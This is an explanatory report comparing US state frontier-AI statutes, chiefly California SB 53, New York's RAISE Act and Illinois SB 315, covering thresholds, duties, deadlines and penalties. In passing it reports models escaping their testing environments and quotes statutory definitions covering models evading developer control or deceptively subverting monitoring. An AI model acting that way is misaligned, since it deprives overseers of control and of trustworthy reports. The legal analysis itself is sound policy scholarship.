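# State Frontier-AI Laws in the United States: How Well They Are Drafted, Whether They Can Last, and What Decides Whether They Pass

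## What state frontier-AI laws are, and how to judge a draft

State frontier-AI laws are US state statutes that regulate the companies developing the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Similar bills have failed in some states and are pending in others. The laws target rare, very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help, and their heaviest duties fall on a handful of very large companies. Most state AI legislation addresses other problems. For example, National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and that it binds the businesses that use those systems as well as the firms that build them.

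### Frontier models and their developers

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* stresses that people can adapt the same model to software development, scientific research or public services. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so the enacted laws define frontier models by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. In California, the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

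The figure is a running total of operations, but it is easily mistaken for a speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of the state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes FLOPs as operations "per second". The 10^26 threshold dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

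A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has more legal duties.

### Why states legislate

Congress has passed no general AI law. In 2025 it debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped the idea, according to CSIS. The Trump administration has since tried to discourage state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The administration's scheme for testing models before release, which dates from June 2026, is voluntary.

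A bipartisan group introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported at the start of December that the bill's Democratic author was still reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

Explanations for the delay differ. At the signing of his state's law, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois blamed members of Congress and a president "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) gave more ordinary reasons: a bill has to pass both chambers, and the White House distrusts strict requirements on companies. These explanations can both be true, and under either one, a state that wants binding rules soon has to write its own. The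 risk is a patchwork of different state rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the federal bill, gave uniform standards as his main argument for it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

### How a state bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill, a committee examines and may rewrite it, and each chamber then votes. If the chambers pass different versions, a conference committee with members from both tries to agree on one. The wording that both chambers approve is the enrolled text, which goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

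Earlier versions of a bill can mislead readers about its final text. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 had no duty to hire an outside evaluator when its author first proposed it, gained one in July 2025, and had lost it by the time the text was enrolled. Illinois' SB 315 changed even more. It began in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. It became an AI bill when the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced "everything after the enacting clause". The Senate passed the new text on 21 May 2026, and the legislature finished with it eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

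In New York, the governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second one, called a chapter amendment, which rewrites the law just signed. This happened to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December. Legislators introduced the agreed amendment in January 2026, and it became law in March, according to *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. The superseded wording still causes errors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues on the Illinois law of July 2026, attributes a $100 million compute-cost test and a 100-person casualty threshold to New York, but CSIS assigns both to the earlier version of RAISE.

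Staff lawyers do much of the writing, and they may know little about the subject. WVTF's *Delegate* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a research commission of Virginia's legislature told lawmakers that the state's bill-drafting office has "limited technology law expertise". The commission added that outside counsel might be the cheaper remedy. This finding covers only one state, but AI bills need precise technical definitions, and any office with little such expertise will find them hard to write.

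### The main bills

The table is current to the start of December 2026. Most of the bill numbers and votes come from Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list covering five states up to 3 August. New York's start date comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| State | Bill | Status | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | Not law | Veto in September 2024 |
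| California | SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Law, in force | Signature 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act (A 6453-B / S 6953-B), with chapter amendment (A 9449 / S 8828) | Law, not yet in force | Signature 19 December 2025; amendment March 2026; start 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law, not yet in force | Signature 6 July 2026; start 1 January 2027, main duties from 1 January 2028 |
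| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | Not law; a frontier act is now part of the bill in the next row | See next row |
| Massachusetts | H 5576 / S 3228, economic development bill | In conference committee | House vote 8 July 2026; Senate vote 24 July 2026; deadline 5 January 2027 |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Not law; at an early stage in June 2026 | Introduction in 2025 |
| Utah | HB 286 | Not law | No signature |
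| Illinois | HB 3506; HB 4705 / SB 3261; HB 4799 / SB 3312; SB 3444 | Failed | 2025–2026 session |
| New York | A 3356, Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act | Failed | 2025–2026 session |

Michigan and Utah appear not to have enacted laws of this type. The evidence is partly their absence from AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which dates from late October and lists only California, New York and Illinois as states that have. Michigan's bill has a Republican sponsor, Sarah Lightner, whom Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentioned alongside the Democrats who wrote bills in other states.

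Massachusetts is still deciding whether to adopt AI rules. Its Senate attached them to a $575 million borrowing package just after midnight on 24 July (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). In August, the House and Governor Maura Healey had yet to accept the rules (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). In mid-November, NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported that the package was still in conference committee, with no sense of urgency there. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026).

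The table leaves out some related statutes. California has also enacted SB 813, a framework for outside organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, a state registry of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 / SB 384 deals with similar verification organisations. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. In *United States*, Tam distinguishes this law from the three main statutes.

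### What the enacted laws have in common

The three statutes share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statutes define this roughly as the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties (usually more than 50 people) or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Developers must also report to the state, within a fixed time, any event of a kind the statute lists as a critical safety incident. A company that breaks these rules faces civil penalties. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, employees who disclose dangers or violations. New York's legislature removed such protection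 from RAISE before the final text, as CSIS points out, though lawyers often count it as part of the template. Only Illinois requires an independent audit of whether the developer complies with the law and with its own framework.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three similar laws as an apparently coordinated set. CSIS adds that key state lawmakers worked together, that the same few companies and many of the same experts commented on each bill, and that the large developers had already adopted many of the laws' measures voluntarily. This overlap with existing practice helps explain both why the laws passed and why some critics find them insubstantial.

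### Four tests for a draft

A reader can judge any of these bills by whether it is clear, workable and durable, and whether it can pass. These four criteria don't measure how much a law would reduce the danger, and a bill could do well on all of them while requiring very little.

A law is clear if a company can tell from the text whether the law covers it and what it must then do. The first version of RAISE did not make developers' duties clear, because it banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and left them to guess which risks were unreasonable. Courts routinely apply reasonableness standards in negligence cases, but they can draw on many earlier rulings on accidents, and no such record exists yet for frontier models.

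A duty is workable if the company can carry it out and somebody else can check that it did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer that has published a model, for example, cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines.

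Durability concerns what happens to a law after it is signed. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it. They also review compelled disclosure, a legal duty to publish or report information, under the First Amendment. Congress can displace state law altogether, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" leaves stricter state rules in place, while a "ceiling" overrides them. Changes in technology can also make a law outdated. An earlier version of RAISE covered small models made by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of larger models, but CSIS observes that it might not have covered an equally dangerous small model made with another technique.

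Enactability, the political test, is whether a bill can win a majority in both chambers and then the governor's signature. SB 1047 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it.

These aims can conflict. Most plainly, a stronger bill is often harder to pass. SB 53 became law a year after the veto of SB 1047, but without the earlier bill's shutdown duty, annual audits or largest penalties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, with the most demanding proposals failing and the moderate ones passing. This is only a tendency in a small number of bills. Illinois kept its audit clause and still passed SB 315 with support from both parties and parts of the industry, although it put off the first audits until 2028.

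Vague wording can also help a bill pass. If one legislator wants outside testing of every model and another wants none, both may support a duty to take "appropriate" precautions, because each expects their own reading to prevail. But courts then have to settle the disagreement, and until they do, companies don't know what the law requires of them.

A company can tell immediately whether it has crossed a threshold set as a fixed number of operations, but that number becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from less compute. To address this, SB 53 has California's technology department recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. This keeps the threshold clear and leaves the decision with elected members, though it delays updates somewhat.

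Of the four, enactability is the hardest to judge from the text, because a bill's chances can change while its wording stays the same. CSIS concluded in its analysis to June 2026 that compulsory shutdown provisions had lost support. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, released recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments. They are still far from being an enrolled bill, but Newsom now supports a kind of provision that helped make SB 1047 controversial in 2024.

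## Whom the laws cover: thresholds and definitions in the texts

A frontier-AI law binds a company only if the model meets the law's definition and the company counts as its developer. The bills define both mostly through numerical thresholds, but the thresholds measure different things. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE used the amount of computing in a training run and the cost of that run. The enacted laws kept the computing measure but replaced training cost with the developer's annual revenue. Michigan's HB 4668 relies on spending thresholds.

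### The scope clauses compared

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". According to AGORA's archive copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), training had to use more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and the computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. Because chips can do some of the work in either kind of arithmetic, counting both kept developers from avoiding the threshold by switching from one to the other.

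A second tier dealt with companies that build on other people's models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The original developer stayed responsible for lesser changes if the result counted as a "derivative". The definition of that term seems to be badly drafted. It included unmodified copies, but it included copies fine-tuned with less computing only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill left out copies fine-tuned for less, which are surely the most common kind.

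The first RAISE text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same two main tests but measured cost more narrowly. It counted only computing for "the final training run", which left out abandoned attempts and experiments. It also counted a model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its computing cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, which can bring it close to the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

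The duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's frontier model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties. In practice, the distillation clause applied to the small models of companies that had already spent heavily on training. It did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model. An earlier print from the New York State Senate had instead put a $5 million test in the definition of a large developer.

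SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the final RAISE text, an amendment printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), have nearly identical definitions. Both apply the 10^26 threshold only to a "foundation model", meaning a model with broad training data, a general purpose and the ability to adapt to many distinct tasks. The earlier bills did not require this generality, so SB 1047 could have covered a model that can only design proteins. The California and New York laws exclude such a model, however much computing went into it.

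Both laws count the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the total. (Reinforcement learning has a model try tasks and strengthens whatever earns a reward.) President Biden's executive order had left unclear whether this later training counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned that a developer could stop just below the line and then add capability through heavy fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, because they estimated that it begins to improve performance measurably at 14.4%. California and New York count all of it, which is simpler and avoids disputes over whether a project crossed a percentage cutoff.

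A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. Illinois' SB 315 uses the same two figures, and the pending federal FRONTIER Act has the same compute threshold. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes two limits specific to New York's law. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

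### Lighter and heavier duties

In California and New York, a company that passes the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the one of $500 million has only a few duties. It must publish a basic report with each new model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, it also may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

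Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in their model reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In New York they must also file a statement of ownership and help pay for the office that administers the law.

Published accounts of the laws sometimes blur this distinction. Gluck lists summaries of risk assessments among the things that "a frontier developer" must publish, and treats assessments of internal use as part of the public report. Both statutes require the summaries only from large developers, who send those on internal use to the state in confidence. A start-up that relied on Gluck's comparison would prepare for work it does not have to do.

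The lighter tier was a late addition to SB 53. Before a committee hearing in July 2025, the bill imposed its full list of duties on any developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The committee then proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to the earlier of two analyses with the same title, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Companies below that line would have had no developer duties. By September the line had risen to $500 million, and companies below it had the shorter list of duties, according to the committee's later *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Compared with the July amendment, the September version reduced the duties of mid-sized companies and restored some duties for the smallest ones.

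### One model, two developers

An invented model shows how much the wording matters. It has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its training data come to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Roughly two of them produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to correct it. The first training run therefore takes about

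6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 72% of the threshold. Suppose that the developer then spends half as much again, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, or 8% above the line.

Two hypothetical companies each train this model. Northfield is an established software firm with annual revenue of $2 billion. Larkspur is a start-up with annual revenue of $40 million and ample funding from investors.

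| Bill | After the first run | After the later training | Northfield's duties | Larkspur's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Outside | Inside if the later training counts and the cost exceeds $100 million | Full, if the model is inside | Same as Northfield |
| RAISE, first text | Outside | Inside on the same two conditions | Full, if the model is inside | Same as Northfield |
| SB 53 | Outside | Inside | Heavier list | Lighter list |
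| RAISE, final text | Outside | Inside, given a link to New York | Heavier list | Lighter list |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside | Inside if later training counts, as in California | Heavier list | Lighter list |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Depends on spending | Depends on spending | Depends on spending | Depends on spending |

The result is least certain under SB 1047. Its second tier does not apply, because it concerned the fine-tuning of a covered model, and this model was not covered after its first run. The state could argue that the later work was more training and belonged in the total, while the developer could reply that the bill's drafters, having written a separate rule for fine-tuning, did not mean to count it under the main one.

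The cost test adds a second uncertainty. If one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the full 1.08 × 10^26 operations take 30 million chip-hours. At $4 an hour, the computing costs $120 million and the model meets the cost test. At $3, it costs $90 million and the same model is exempt. Because SB 1047 used prices at the start of training, two developers could have trained identical models a few months apart and had only one of them covered by the law.

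Under SB 53 and the final RAISE text, when a company is covered depends on its plans. If Northfield intends the later training from the beginning, it is a frontier developer as soon as the first run starts. If it decides on the later training afterwards, it becomes one only then. To tell which had happened, a regulator would need the company's internal planning documents.

### How many models and companies qualify

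Counts of covered models are estimates and quickly go out of date. Using a public database from the research group Epoch, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. Around 20 appeared to be above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The first count is almost certainly out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a projection that some models would take roughly 100 times as much computing to train in 2026 as in 2023. It is still fair to say that a handful of companies have the heavier duties, but nobody outside those companies can draw up an exact list.

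The main obstacle is that developers often do not publish how much compute they used, and the laws do not require them to. California and New York require model reports to list supported languages, for example, but not training compute. Outsiders therefore have to guess at parameters, data and later training, and near the threshold a modest error can put a model on the wrong side. Even someone who knew exactly how much compute the invented model's first run used would need to know whether later training used more than 39% of that amount, which would bring the total above 10^26 operations.

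Lists of "frontier models" in the ordinary sense don't show which models the laws cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues 2025), written for the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B among its examples of frontier models in March 2025. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, it would need some 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many as the invented model. It is very unlikely to have come near the legal threshold.

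New York will soon provide better information about companies. According to Gluck, its law requires the new office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed their statements. The list will not cover smaller frontier developers, and it need not identify which of a company's models crossed the threshold.

### Weaknesses of the thresholds

QwQ-32B also illustrates the oldest complaint about compute thresholds, and one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, which is that a model trained with little compute can still be capable. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and that enlarging a trained model instead of starting afresh, known as model expansion, saves between 20% and 76%. They recommend that regulators adjust for these savings. But if Northfield had built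 its first-run model by expansion, its 7.2 × 10^25 operations would be adjusted to somewhere between 9 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. The lower figure is below the threshold and the upper one is three times the threshold, so whether the model crossed it would depend on a disputable assumption about the saving rather than on a count of operations.

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote in a footnote, took another approach. It extended to any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That would have caught efficient newcomers, but companies would have had to predict benchmark scores before they began training. A plain compute threshold can be defended on the grounds that developers can apply it in advance and that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model.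 A distilled model also needs a powerful model to learn from, and the developer of that larger model may well have duties already. But those duties do not extend to the distilled model. If Larkspur distils Northfield's model, Northfield's safety framework need not cover what Larkspur makes.

None of the compute thresholds count inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. A model that works on a problem for longer often does better. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 above the usual efficient level can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes perform like one at the threshold. One reason for leaving inference out is practical. The user pays for extra inference with every question, whereas training is a one-off cost, and a developer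 cannot know before release how much users will spend. The California and New York laws also capture some of the effect indirectly, because they count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length as part of training.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a small company can have a frontier model. In SB 53, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but Larkspur is small and at the frontier. It has the same model as Northfield, yet it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. The case for the revenue test is that frameworks and assessments cost money, and that auditors can check revenue far more easily than risk. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the act that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

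The affiliate rule deals with the most obvious way to abuse the revenue test, which is to move AI work into a subsidiary with no revenue. If Northfield did this, the subsidiary would still be a large frontier developer. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A wealthy investor without control is not an affiliate, so Larkspur could take billions of dollars from one and stay in the lighter tier.

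The affiliate rule combines companies' revenue but not their computing, which matters if companies split a training run. A single company cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages, since the total includes later training. But suppose Northfield does the first run of 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and Larkspur buys the model and does the remaining 3.6 × 10^25. The finished product is a frontier model, yet on one reading of SB 53 neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has itself "used" more than 10^26 operations. New York's text addresses this, at least where the companies planned the split together, by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The definitions in SB 53 have no such phrase. The wording that creates this gap also has a good purpose, because without it any business that lightly fine-tuned a published frontier model might have become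 a frontier developer.

Under the first RAISE text, if a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer also took over its duties. The definitions in SB 53 and the final RAISE text have no such rule. They define a developer as someone who trains a model, so a buyer who only runs one is not a developer.

Models that never leave the company raise a separate problem because many of the laws' duties depend on deployment. SB 1047 required precautions before training began, and again before the developer used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation. The first RAISE text defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use. SB 53 and the final RAISE text define it as making the model available to a third party, so a purely internal model needs no public report. Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state their summaries, and every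 frontier developer must report critical safety incidents wherever they occur. Larkspur would therefore have almost no duties for an internal model until an incident occurred. Defenders could argue that the public has less need of a report on a product it cannot use, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

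### Ways to update a threshold

These weaknesses grow as training becomes more efficient, so it matters who can change the definitions. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to provide for new metrics as well as new threshold values.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, with the old numbers remaining in force until it did. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which would have risen only with inflation. This would have weakened the rulemaking power, because the agency could not have reached a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train, however low it set the compute threshold.

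The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given a similar power to the attorney general, who could have redefined "large developer" every year. This power was also limited, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the attorney general found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have reported this to the legislature, which would have had to pass a new statute to cover them.

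The enacted SB 53 leaves even the numerical thresholds to the legislature. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after. It may propose tests based on capability, but under the act it should also prefer definitions that a company can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test is hard to apply before training because nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but outsiders cannot easily verify it while developers keep their figures private. The instructions therefore tend to favour keeping a compute threshold, perhaps with a duty to disclose the figure.

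New York gave its new office rulemaking authority (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An agency that implements a law ordinarily cannot change a number the law fixes, and the final RAISE text fixes both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million. The office can recommend changes to the statute in its annual reports, the first due in 2028. New York may therefore end up with an arrangement for updating the thresholds that is close to California's but starts a year later.

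The European Union gives its regulator more freedom. The European Commission can amend the compute threshold and can also designate an individual model below it as posing systemic risk. Designation is the most direct way to cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but it means a developer can no longer tell from the text alone whether the law applies.

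## What the laws require: duties, deadlines and penalties in the texts

A company that falls within the definitions has much the same duties in all three states. The acts share most of their wording, including whole lists, and differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and remedies. They mostly bind a large frontier developer to its own safety framework, and none of them sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

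The table compares the statutory text in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the enrolled version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, final text | Illinois SB 315 |
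|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Risk summaries in model report | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of the developer's choice | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule with the office's agreement | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; unclear whether the agency must agree |
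| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with court remedies | None | Yes, but no court remedies in the act itself |
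| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Main penalties, through the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the office | The whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

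Section 15(c) of the enrolled Illinois text sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Some published summaries instead give California's 15-day deadline, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both have the correct figure.

### The meaning of catastrophic risk

Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in the three acts. A risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material", and the more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

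- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The limits leave out some very large harms. If a model carried out 10,000 unconnected thefts of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid and directed it at every step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. That exclusion is odd because California's own findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. Criminal law already deals with human hackers, which may be why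 the drafters added the oversight condition, but it also deals with people who build weapons, and the weapons clause has no such condition.

The acts also exclude risks from information that is available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The restriction on sources is sensible, because without it each developer could excuse dangerous answers by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. A further exclusion covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion appears to have no effect, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

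"Materially contribute" is probably the phrase that courts would find hardest to apply. If a model corrects one error in a terrorist's twenty-step plan, it may be unclear whether the plan would have failed without the correction or the terrorist would have found the error within a day. The first version of RAISE had narrower wording. According to Gluck, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". Courts have long experience with similar phrases in injury cases. But the looser phrase causes fewer problems here than it would in a rule about compensation, because companies mainly use it to decide which risks to study. A company that isn't sure whether a risk is material can include it in its framework with little extra work. The decision is harder just after an incident, when the company has 72 hours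 to report.

### Frameworks and model reports

A safety framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

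California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Gluck thinks the difference between the two verbs may have no substance, though "handles" might suggest that the state expects more evidence of practice. The words "in detail", which her comparison omits, are likely to matter more because they let the attorney general argue that a framework full of generalities does not comply.

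Even in New York, a framework must describe practices but need not meet a set standard for them. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. Latham & Watkins call the passage on outside evaluators a "self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to have an audit.

The model report is due before or at release. A large developer's risk summaries must include its assessment results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can put the whole report in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Illinois wants the summaries in machine-readable form to make developers' claims easier to verify.

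A "substantially modified" version of a model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Northfield, the invented software firm, could set a high threshold and release a series of smaller updates without new reports. A court might reject a definition that made the duty meaningless, but the texts don't limit how high the threshold can be.

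The rule on internal use has a similar weakness. Developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, but no clause directly requires them to carry one out. The duty to assess comes from the framework, so its strength depends on what the company has promised there. The Illinois clause is also badly punctuated, so its closing words, "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", could refer to the schedule for the summaries or only to written updates. Morrison Foerster reads them as referring to the schedule.

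Developers may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. "Necessary" is a strict standard, but developers apply it first, and no agency has to approve the redactions. New York's act lets its office consider a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which could improve the state's access.

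Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and large ones also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement can still break the law.

### Incidents and the reporting clock

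The acts list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

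Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody died or was injured as a result. By then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the theft.

California's whistleblower chapter has a second, broader definition, which includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage and applies to foundation models below the frontier threshold. This definition affects which employees are protected, not what the company must report. Gluck's comparison adds property loss to the loss-of-control incidents and mentions a New York requirement of "demonstrable evidence", but neither is in the reporting definitions of the enacted texts.

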